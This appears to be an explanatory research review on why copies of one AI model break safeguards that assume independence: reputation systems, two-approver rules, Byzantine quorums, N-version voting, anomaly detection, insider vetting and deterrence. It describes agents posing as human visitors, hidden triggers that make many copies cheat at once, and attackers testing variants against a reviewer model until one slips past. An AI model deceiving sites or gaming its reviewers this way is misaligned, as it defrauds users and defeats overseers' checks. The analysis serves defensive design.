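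The identifiers already in wide use are much weaker. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents and their ratings on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. Registration links an agent to a blockchain address, but anyone can create as many addresses as they like, so the number of registered identities doesn't show how many principals there are.

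The ratings in these registries look much as the theory predicts. Zhang, Luo and Kate cite a study of three blockchains that flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as likely members of coordinated campaigns, because they had received their first funds from the same source. Some of those reviewers may be honest people who used the same service. But a single top rating could lift the median agent above a typical threshold for trust, and posting one cost between 0.27 and 5.5 cents.

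Even if agents have strong identifiers, an agent can leave its identifier off and pose as a human. To prevent that, a site would have to ask humans for credentials too, and nobody could then take part casually. Common standards for agent identity are also missing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list them among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

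### Trust that follows real dealings

Another approach doesn't require anyone to prove who they are. Suppose you would risk $10 on Ann because she has served you well, and Ann would risk $10 on Carl. You might then risk up to $10 on Carl, even though you have never met him. If Carl creates 10,000 fake accounts that trust each other with millions, he still can't get more than $10 of your trust through Ann, because all of it has to pass through her $10 link to him.

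Across a whole network, attackers also can't gain more trust than honest users extend to them. If we treat trust as water and each link as a pipe, the flow from honest users to fakes can't exceed the total capacity of the pipes between the two groups. Adding fakes, or widening the pipes among the fakes, doesn't raise that limit.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, apply this to payments between agents. They did the work at Circle, which stands to gain if such markets grow. Circle issues the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied. Their data cover x402, the largest system through which agents pay for online services. Between March and August 2026, about 163,000 buyers made 66 million payments to some 50,000 providers. These payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

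Anduin ranks providers that a buyer hasn't used yet. It starts from the providers she has already paid, finds other buyers who paid the same ones, and looks at where else those buyers spent money. An attacker's fake buyers can pay the attacker's own provider any amount and lose only a small transaction fee, because the attacker gets the rest back. But to influence the ranking, they also have to pay the providers she already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's score can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid to those providers, however many fake buyers there are.

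They tested three versions on 813 buyers who had spent a total of $41,331. With the best version, making a fake provider rank first for all of these buyers would have cost an attacker $8,259, or 20% of what the buyers had spent. With an ordinary method, which counts how many similar buyers paid a provider, the same attack would have cost $358. The two methods were about equally good at recommending providers. About 23% of the time, each ranked first the new provider that the buyer went on to choose.

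The protection is weaker in other cases. An attacker targeting only the largest buyer would need $291, 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. Getting a fake provider into everyone's top 25 would cost $554. New buyers get no rankings until they have paid someone. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a seller who gives good service for a year and then starts to cheat.

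The formula has another weakness, because it limits each fake provider separately. Once the fake buyers have paid the real providers, they can send money to a second and a third fake provider for little more than the transaction fees, and each will get the same score as the first. So $8,259 might buy several of the top places instead of one. *MeritRank* (2022) raises a similar objection to an earlier family of ratings based on flows and random walks, in which many fakes along the same path can each have a positive reputation.

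AgentValve avoids this problem by using up trust. Researchers at Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs, a blockchain company, designed it to approve or block payments rather than rank providers. A $5 payment needs a path from buyer to seller with at least $5 of unused trust on every link, and it ties up $5 on each link until the buyer reports back. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust becomes available again and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth another $5. If the buyer complains, the $5 of trust on each link is permanently lost. A thousand fake sellers behind one link therefore have to share the trust available on that link.

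In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount honest users could lose stayed the same. Under simple rules that counted good reviews or added up past sales, that amount grew in proportion to the number of fakes, reaching 10,000 times the original. New sellers can buy a first link for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive, so splitting into many identities saves them no money.

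This protection has two drawbacks for honest users. Approving a common kind of payment costs between 4 and 21 cents on the Ethereum blockchain, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. The system also rejects many honest payments. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a trust network from real Ethereum transactions and found that 44% of the payments they tried exceeded what any combination of paths could carry. Even with the most generous settings, the system approved only half. It approved nearly all payments in larger and denser artificial networks, so the problem may shrink if such markets grow.

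The limit on losses also applies only at a given moment. A buyer may not discover a fraud before the deadline for complaints, for example when an agent buys false data that look right. The system then releases the trust, and the seller can cheat again.

Both designs are still research projects. Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on past payments, and Zhang, Luo and Kate ran AgentValve on a private test blockchain. Agent markets today mostly count payments or ratings, or rely on someone to choose providers by hand.

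### A million people and one model

Trust-flow ratings limit fake accounts to the trust that honest users give them, but copies of a popular model may have earned a lot of trust honestly. Suppose buyers have extended $50 of trust to each of 1,000 providers. If ten of these are run by ordinary crooks, the buyers can lose $500 at once. If 300 of them run on the same model and one trigger makes them all cheat on the same day, the buyers can lose $15,000. The fees, probation periods and need for good reviews that kept out Sybils would not have kept out these 300, because none of them is a fake.

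Personhood credentials leave a similar gap. Suppose a million verified people each have one vote in a public consultation, and 55% of them favour a proposal. Of the million, 300,000 let their agents read the documents and vote on their behalf, and all the agents use the same model. The other 700,000 vote directly, 385,000 for and 315,000 against. If the 300,000 had also voted directly, they would have split in the same proportion, and the proposal would have passed by 100,000 votes.

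Now suppose a quirk of training makes the model slightly biased against this kind of proposal, so that only 35% of the agents vote for it. That adds 105,000 votes for and 195,000 against, and the proposal fails by 490,000 to 510,000. Every voter was a real person who voted once, and nobody rented a credential or broke a rule, but 300,000 of the votes came from something close to a single judgement.

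If an identifier named the model as well as the principal, the organisers could see how many votes came from each model. But if they gave less weight to votes cast through a popular model, they would penalise people simply for choosing the same software as many others.

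## Two-person rules, quorums and other checks that need independence

Many companies require two employees to approve a large payment. If a company gives both jobs to AI agents that run on the same model, the two approvals may amount to a single judgement. A consultation with a million votes can fail in the same way.

### What a second signature adds

Suppose each of two approvers has a probability p of being hostile, meaning willing to pass a fraudulent payment. If the approvers are independent, the chance that both are hostile is p². If p is one in a thousand, requiring the second approver lowers the risk to one in a million.

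The risk is higher if whatever makes one approver hostile tends to make the other hostile too. If ρ is the correlation between them, then:

chance that both are hostile = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance of a coincidence, and the second term comes from what the approvers have in common. With ρ at 0.9, the risk is about nine in ten thousand, so adding a second approver cuts the risk by only a tenth. Even with ρ at 0.01, the risk is eleven in a million, eleven times as high as for independent approvers.

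Employees aren't fully independent either, since two friends may plan a theft together. But a company can pair people from different departments who hardly know each other, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights wherever the company uses them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for panels of AI reviewers, therefore treats reviewers from one model family as highly correlated, with a correlation (ρ) as high as 1, unless test results justify a lower figure.

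### Adding more copies

The company could require more than two approvers. Let Θ be the chance that any one approver passes a fraudulent payment on a given day. Θ may change from day to day because of something that affects all the approvers, such as a software update or a misleading message. Given that day's Θ, each approver decides independently. The chance that all k approvers pass the fraud is then the average of Θ^k over many days.

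In each row below, Θ averages one in a thousand, so a single approver is equally risky in all of them.

| How Θ behaves | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 on one day in 100, otherwise 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 on one day in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

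The top row shows a shared rate and the bottom row a shared trigger. In the bottom row Θ is always 0 or 1, so raising it to a power doesn't change it, and a hundred copies give no more protection than one. In the middle row, each extra copy cuts the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Larger groups often use a quorum, a minimum number of votes that a decision needs. Computer scientists have worked out how large a group must be to survive a given number of traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors.

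Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose one general, the commander, sends orders to the other two, Ann and Bob. Ann hears "attack" from the commander, but Bob tells her that his order was "retreat". Either Bob is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and Ann can't tell which. If the commander is loyal, she has to attack, so she must always follow the order she received. The same reasoning applies to Bob. A treacherous commander can then send one of them to attack and the other to retreat. Lamport and colleagues extended the argument to show that tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

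Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, but only if the generals can tell when a message is missing. On the internet a missing message looks the same as a late one, so the limit applies again. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why. Suppose n computers keep copies of the same records and up to f of them may be faulty. The system can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty computers may never answer. But the silent computers may only be slow, in which case up to f of those that did reply could be faulty. The other n − 2f replies must outnumber these f faulty ones, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

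A committee of ten can tolerate three faulty members if each decision needs seven votes. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. If at most three members are faulty, at least one shared member is honest and won't vote for two conflicting decisions.

Now suppose four of the ten seats run on one bad model. If the six honest seats split three and three, the bad four can vote with both sides, and two contradictory decisions each get seven votes. The four can also block every decision by not voting, since the other six seats can't supply seven votes.

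### Where independence comes in

The guarantee requires only that at most f seats are faulty, not that the faulty seats act independently. The traitors in the 1982 paper "may do anything they wish", and Castro and Liskov allow for an attacker who coordinates all the faulty computers.

People usually assume faults are independent when they choose f. If each of ten seats has a separate 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that four or more are faulty is about two in a million. If four of the seats run on the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance is at least 1%, or about five thousand times as high. The theorem still holds, but its condition is much more likely to fail in the second case.

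Authors differ on whether to say that Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures. Castro and Liskov write "We assume independent node failures", and advise giving each computer different software, a different administrator and a different password. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* likewise attributes this assumption to classical Byzantine fault tolerance. But in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, published the following month, He and Yu (2026) write that faulty participants may collude and that "no independence is assumed". He and Yu are right about the theorem, but the earlier wording better describes how engineers come to believe that no more than f computers will fail.

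A committee can apply the same arithmetic to models instead of seats. A committee of ten can tolerate one bad model only if no model holds more than three seats, so it needs at least four models. If every model holds the same number of seats, the committee needs at least 3m + 1 models to tolerate m bad ones.

Even a committee whose members all follow the rules can make a bad decision. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu give the example of a request to let a software account change live systems that it could previously only read. Every reviewer signs correctly, replies on time and votes only once, but a quorum wrongly judges the request to be safe. To account for this, He and Yu add a separate allowance for reviewers that follow the protocol but may all endorse the same bad change. A decision is safe only if it requires more votes than these reviewers and the ordinary traitors could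 cast together.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped for independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's output. A simpler two-version form controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If the two programs disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures.

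*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more.

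Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127.

The students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but the two can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point where the angle is measured can be either between the other two or at one end. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them.

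Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, and had not claimed that it never works.

### Code from different models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, using the original specification. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

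The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. The program used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. About 68% of the possible groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. This suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes, including those of one program that failed over 10,000 times, but left almost all the shared ones.

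Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems and discarded the solutions that failed basic tests. The remaining solutions were fully correct 88% of the time on average, compared with 91% for groups of five that voted.

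Groups of three from more than one model achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, compared with 27% for groups of three from a single model. Single-model groups of five achieved 24%, so extra copies didn't make up the difference.

Asking for an unconventional solution, or for step-by-step reasoning, barely changed how similar the failures were. A company that tells one copy to act as an accountant and another as an auditor may therefore gain little independence. Failures were also more similar on unusual inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, and these are inputs a careful checker should look for.

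These were contest problems, and some of the models were old by 2026, so the percentages may not apply to the best current systems. Nogueira and colleagues argue that shared mistakes would, if anything, be more common in ordinary software, because its vaguer instructions give programmers more ways to misunderstand the task together.

### Answers from 38 models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would give the same wrong answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, correcting for the length of the responses and the characters in them. Compression programs save space by finding repeated patterns, so responses with similar patterns compress well together.

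They then gave the models ten benchmarks of questions with definite answers. Pairs of models that differed more on the compression measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, even among equally capable pairs. Differences in the meaning of their responses poorly predicted shared wrong answers after controlling for the compression measure.

Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Choosing for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 instead of 71.6, and the remaining questions had no majority answer. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is small partly because the models differ little, even though they came from 20 providers.

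It is unclear whether better models will fail in less similar ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more correlated as capability increased.

### Shared mistakes and hostile intent

None of these experiments tested checkers that were trying to do harm. A model that draws the wrong circle may be trying to draw the right one and failing because the problem is hard, whereas a hostile checker approves a payment that it knows, or could work out, is fraudulent.

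Correlated mistakes are only weak evidence of correlated hostility. Models trained on the same textbooks may misunderstand geometry in the same way but differ greatly in how readily they cheat, as Gray Swan's tests showed. But similar mistakes do show that separate developers can produce models with the same faults, which might include a harmful disposition.

Two models that make independent mistakes may not turn hostile independently. They might err on completely different questions in every test, yet both respond to a trigger that no test contained. Hostile checkers can also coordinate on one wrong answer, whereas honest checkers that go wrong may give different wrong answers, so that none gets a majority. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack is a reason to stop checkers from communicating before they vote.

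One hostile actor can also exploit the mistakes of honest checkers. Suppose two reviewers run on the same model, and each misses 1% of malicious code changes. An attacker with access to that model can privately try hundreds of versions of a change until one gets past it. That version will get past both reviewers if they always miss the same 1%, but will probably still be caught if their mistakes are random and independent. The average risk on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone who can choose what the reviewers see.

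### Mixing model families

The obvious fix is to use models from different developers. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu tested a mixed panel on proposed changes to cloud systems, such as opening a database to the internet. They used 500 invented scenarios and left the ambiguous ones out of the safety results. A single AI reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3% and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds longer.

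That is a large improvement, but the mix of models wasn't the only change. The panel also had more reviewers, gave them different roles, weighted their votes by past reliability, and let some veto a change. Vetoes alone would reduce unsafe approvals, though they would also block more safe changes. Measuring what the mix of models adds would require a comparison with the same panel built from copies of one model.

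A mixed panel also costs more to run and includes more models that could be bad. If each of four models has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is nearly 4%. The panel is safer only if its rules still work when any one model is bad. If every seat could approve payments alone, the mixed panel would be almost four times as risky as a panel of copies.

### Giving people some of the seats

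People don't run on a model's weights, so a fault in a model can't directly make them vote wrongly. The committee of ten needs seven votes for a decision, so if people hold four of the seats, the six agents can't decide anything without at least one person's agreement.

But that person may agree because of the machine's verdict. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. It would be better to have people record their own decisions first, though this takes longer. People also share biases with each other, as the students' programs showed.

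Human attention is limited as well. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. So a company would have to reserve human votes for a few decisions. Ghanem proposes choosing these by how serious and reversible the consequences are, how urgent the decision is, how easily a machine can check it, and how likely an attacker is to interfere.

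An ordinary program can do some checks without a person or a language model, such as verifying that a payment is below a limit or that the recipient is on an approved list. It won't share a language model's blind spots, but it can catch only the faults that somebody wrote it to look for.

### Separate sources of information

Different models can still make the same wrong decision if they all read the same wrong information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes reviewers who rely on the same out-of-date measurements, the same document or the same software tool. Three approvals based on one false report provide no more evidence than one approval. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had likewise drawn the same false conclusion from one paper.

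He and Yu count the smallest number of faults at the source that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved. If an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five share a data feed, the count is one, because a single error in the feed can mislead all three.

Adding reviewers to a panel without requiring more approvals doesn't help if one source can already mislead enough of them to approve an action. If three reviewers rely on that source and the panel requires three approvals, they can approve the action whether the panel has five members or fifty. To make this harder, the panel has to require more approvals or give some of the three a different source.

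The reviewers' sources must also not share an origin. If two reviewers consult different online services that draw on the same database, an error in that database can mislead both. For example, before deleting a database that appears unused, one reviewer could check network traffic, another the signals sent by running programs, and a third the database's transaction log.

Giving reviewers separate sources can help even if they all run on one model, since a false reading would then reach only some of them. It doesn't protect against a fault in the model itself, and the method misses any shared source its designers don't know about. He and Yu support the method with proofs and simulations, which show how errors spread through a panel but not how often real reviewers would accept them.

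### Measuring independence

A list of different developers isn't proof that checkers are independent, so several authors propose measuring how often they fail together. Ghanem does this for a builder, which writes code, and a checker, which looks for flaws in it. For a given task, let b be the chance that the builder leaves a flaw and t the chance that the checker misses it. Across all tasks:

chance that a flaw escapes = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

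The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws on the same tasks that the builder tends to get wrong. Suppose 10% of tasks are hard, and on these the builder has a 55% chance of introducing a flaw and the checker has a 55% chance of missing it. On the other 90%, both chances are 5%. Each chance averages 10% across all tasks, so if they were independent, a flaw would get through in 1% of tasks. Because the two agents struggle with the same tasks, the actual figure is 3.25%.

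A tester can detect this by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted without the builder's help. In the example, the checker misses 32.5% of the builder's flaws and 10% of planted ones spread evenly over the tasks. That is a ratio of 3.25, so the checker's usual score greatly exaggerates the protection it gives against this builder. If the ratio were 1, the score would be accurate. The ratio could fall below 1 if the checker was especially good at the tasks the builder found hard.

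Such tests are useful for common faults but much less so for rare ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two approvers fail together less than once in a million cases, a tester would need about three million random cases without a joint failure. Even then, the tests would miss a trigger that appears only in real use or that an attacker hasn't invented yet.

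### When a different checker is worse

Changing suppliers removes only some of the links between models, so it may not make them much more independent. Ghanem notes that models from two companies may have learned from the same public code, including its insecure habits. One company's model may also be derived from another's, and two companies may use the same outside tools.

A different checker may also be less capable. Suppose a strong model misses 2% of fraudulent payments, and the misses of two copies have a correlation of 0.6. If both copies must approve a payment, about 1.2% of frauds get through. The company could replace one copy with a weaker model that misses 20%. If the two models' misses had a correlation of 0.1, about 1.0% of frauds would get through, a slight improvement. At a correlation of 0.2, about 1.5% would, so two copies of the strong model would be safer.

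Majority voting can make weak checkers more harmful. If one strong model votes with two different weak ones, and all three err independently, the majority passes a fraud 4.6% of the time, more than twice as often as the strong model alone. This happens because the two weak models can outvote the strong one when it is right. Nogueira and colleagues saw no benefit from combining even good models this way. Groups made from their two strongest models were fully correct 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the better of the two alone.

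If every checker must approve a payment, adding a weak checker can't let more fraud through, as long as the others check as carefully as before. But the added checker can still reject honest payments. If it blocks 5% of them and the company makes 10,000 payments a month, someone has to sort out up to 500 more blocked payments each month, perhaps the same people the company relies on to check carefully.

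## Detection, vetting and punishment sized for few offenders

False alarms, such as blocking an honest payment, are the main problem for systems that search for rare misconduct. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, leaving ten traces each, account for only 20 of those entries. Even if a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged one honest entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

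Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

### More attackers, better alerts

Let b be the share of sessions on a website that are attacks, d the share of attacks that a detector catches, and f the share of honest sessions that it wrongly flags. Then:

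share of alerts that are real = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose the site has a million sessions a day, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions.

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,100 | 9% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,900 | 91% | 100 |
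| 1 in 10 | about 99,900 | 99% | 1,000 |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but a much larger share of its alerts are correct when attacks are common. If hostile agents became numerous, the problem Axelsson described would therefore go away, but the defence would fail for other reasons.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the site needs about 23 investigators working eight hours a day in the top row and more than 2,000 in the bottom row. The site could instead block every flagged session automatically. In the top row, that would turn away about ten honest visitors for every attacker, which few businesses would accept. In the bottom row, it would turn away one honest visitor for every 110 attackers, so automatic blocking becomes reasonable at about the point where there are too many alerts for people to check.

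Blocking doesn't stop the attacks the detector misses. If each missed attack costs the site $500, its daily loss rises from $500 to $500,000. To get back to one missed attack a day, the detector would have to catch all but one in 100,000. Axelsson briefly considered a much higher base rate, guessing that attacks would have to reach 30% or more to change the calculation, and added that the installation would then no doubt have a serious problem.

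Delay also does more harm when attackers can be copied. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alert, which is wasteful when few users are hackers, and ignoring alerts, which makes the detector useless. Waiting makes sense while an alert is probably false, but if it is probably real and a thousand copies have set it off, every hour of waiting gives all of them another hour to work.

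### When one model makes up much of the crowd

The table uses a 99% detection rate however common attacks are. That may be realistic for signature detection, which looks for known kinds of misconduct, but not for anomaly detection, which learns what is normal and flags whatever is unusual. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks and insiders who misuse their legitimate access, but only if such behavior is rare.

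Suppose a travel site flags any behaviour that appears in fewer than one session in a thousand. In a million sessions, it would flag ten thieves trying out stolen gift cards. But suppose 300,000 of the sessions come from agents running on one model, and a confusing form leads 5% of them to enter a row of zeros as a passport number. Those 15,000 sessions are 1.5% of the total, so the site wouldn't flag the zeros.

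A detector trained on traffic from before the agents arrived would flag the change, though it might raise 15,000 alerts in one morning. If the agents had the habit from their first day on the site, a detector trained on traffic from after they arrived could treat the habit as normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could train an anomaly detector to accept bad acts as normal. A popular model could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

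The opposite mistake is also possible. If 70% of visitors are agents, a person who types slowly and changes her mind about the dates may look unusual.

AI agents already pass for ordinary visitors on websites. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Cequence, which sells protection against bots. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a telephone company's sites. Within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents signed in, read bills and put phones in shopping carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

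A browser update exposed the copies. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, whereas the share of the copies' traffic using it went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. Copies can therefore be easier to notice as a group than one at a time, because they change together. But the company learned only that one operator was running a fleet. The fleet seemed harmless, and the company let it continue.

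Recognising that a visitor is an agent is a different problem from recognising that it is hostile. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software using the name of a well-known consumer agent, all of them trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page. That was about one and a half times the number Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries. At another company, about 82% of the traffic in a month of unauthorised login attempts scored too low to set off conventional bot detection. Cequence caught it by looking at behaviour. This works well for detecting the use of stolen passwords, but a made-up figure in a form is much harder to tell from honest work.

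### Vetting an AI insider

As well as relying on detection, organisations with secrets to protect check people before giving them access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies examine their employees' finances, foreign contacts, criminal records, substance use, work histories and social media. Each of these can point to a human motive or weakness. Someone deep in debt, for example, may be easier to bribe.

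Such checks have a mixed reputation even for people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats thorough vetting, few flagged employees and strong deterrence as evidence that the risk from insiders is low, but concedes that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class security. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes personnel security as a set of customs, many with "little solid basis in evidence".

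Martin and Mercer would still apply its basic structure to AI. They divide protection into measures taken before trusting someone (such as screening), measures taken afterwards (such as continuous monitoring), and foundations (such as governance). They expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, partly because nobody yet knows the early warning signs.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case to the US government. Most of its authors work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The paper points out that models now run on the US military's classified networks, while most rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Those rules generally cover unintentional as well as deliberate harm, so the government could extend them to AI without settling whether a model can have intentions.

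Pistillo and colleagues propose testing models under adversarial conditions that resemble the actual job, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if testing and monitoring failed. The government would also define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model and revoke its access when that behaviour appears. They acknowledge that misconduct in an artificial test doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in use.

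These proposals are sensible, but copies of one model differ from employees in how many are likely to be hostile at once. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is hostile, and vetting catches nine out of ten of those. An organisation that hires a thousand people can expect about one hostile employee, and the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand. If it instead deploys a thousand copies of one model, with the same odds of hostility and detection, there is about a one in a thousand chance that all of them will be hostile, and otherwise none will be.

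An organisation can limit what one spy can learn by giving each employee access to only a few files. That precaution fails if there are a thousand spies who together have access to everything.

Vetting one model instead of many employees also has an advantage, because the organisation can afford to do it more carefully. If vetting costs $5,000 a person, vetting a thousand employees costs $5 million. The organisation could spend all of that on one model and test it on ten thousand slight variations of the same situation, which it could never do with a job applicant.

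Testing still can't cover every situation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent whose training has left it with a subtly wrong version of its organisation's goals, and argues that no test before deployment can detect one. This is true by definition, because the survey applies the term only to agents that behave correctly in tests and diverge later. The argument is no evidence that such agents are common, but it is a good reason to keep checking agents after deployment, as Pistillo and colleagues also recommend.

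A developer can also replace a model overnight, whereas employees stay the same people from one month to the next. If an organisation ran a thousand agents on that model, all of them would change at once while keeping their old names, and the organisation would have vetted only the previous model.

Rules for disqualification need rethinking as well. Suppose each agent commits a serious breach, such as leaking a file, once in 10,000 working days. A person with that rate would average one breach in a forty-year career, and most employers would dismiss them for it. A thousand copies would average one breach every ten working days. If a single breach disqualified the model, the organisation would probably lose its whole AI workforce within a month. If the organisation removed only the copy responsible, it would replace that copy with an identical one. A limit on the rate of breaches would make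 more sense, but someone would have to decide what rate is acceptable.

### Enforcement swamping

Vetting works alongside the fear of punishment, which depends on how many other people offend. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. In his model, the chance of conviction is convictions divided by offences. If courts can convict only a limited number of people, each additional offence lowers every offender's risk of conviction.

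Becker mostly asks how much enforcement a society should buy. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, asks what happens when the amount is fixed, and calls the result enforcement swamping. Let C be the number of offences the authorities can punish in a day, N the number of offenders, g what each gains from one offence a day, and s the cost of the punishment to an offender. Once N exceeds C, each offender's chance of punishment is C/N, so offending pays if:

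g > s × C/N, which is the same as N > C × s/g

Suppose the authorities can punish 100 offences a day, and each punishment is a loss ten times as large as the gain from an offence. If 1,000 people each commit one offence a day, their expected loss equals their gain, and any more offenders would make offending worthwhile on average. With 500 offenders, each has a one in five chance of punishment and an expected loss of twice the gain. With 2,000, the chance falls to one in twenty and the expected loss to half the gain.

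Kleiman gives the example of a car park where a thousand commuters can each pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket by using spaces meant for shoppers. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the average cost is only $3 a day, so nobody has a reason to stop. If everyone parks legally, they will keep doing so because a lone offender is certain to get a ticket. The same rules and attendant can sustain either situation, and the tipping point between them is 300 offenders.

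The orderly car park would fail if all thousand commuters broke the rules on the same day. Kleiman admits this but thinks it unlikely "unless the commuters hold a meeting or form a conspiracy". This view depends on the commuters deciding separately. That assumption fails for copied agents, which can all break the rules at once without a meeting or conspiracy, because one principal can start a thousand of them or one trigger can affect a thousand that belong to different principals.

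Agents that can't be deterred could also weaken deterrence for people. Suppose that in the earlier example 50 people offend each day and all of them face punishment. A fault in a model then adds 1,500 agents that offend regardless of the consequences. If the authorities can't tell the two groups apart, each person's chance of punishment falls to 100/1,550, or about 6%. Offending is then worth the risk for some people who used to obey the rule. Few will notice the change if the fault lasts only a morning, but if it lasts a year, many may have learned to break the rule by the time someone repairs the model.

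### Concentrating punishment

A larger sanction raises the tipping point, but only up to what offenders can pay. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Hiring more enforcers also works. Four parking attendants could write 400 tickets a day, which would bring the average cost of parking illegally to $12, and most of the attendants could leave once commuters had changed their habits.

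Kleiman prefers concentrating enforcement, which can work without new staff. The attendant announces that every car in the first hundred spaces will get a ticket, and starts there each morning. Commuters learn to avoid those spaces, so the attendant has tickets left for the next few rows, and so on until the rule covers the whole car park. The attendant must carry out the threat, because people will ignore the next warning from an authority that bluffs.

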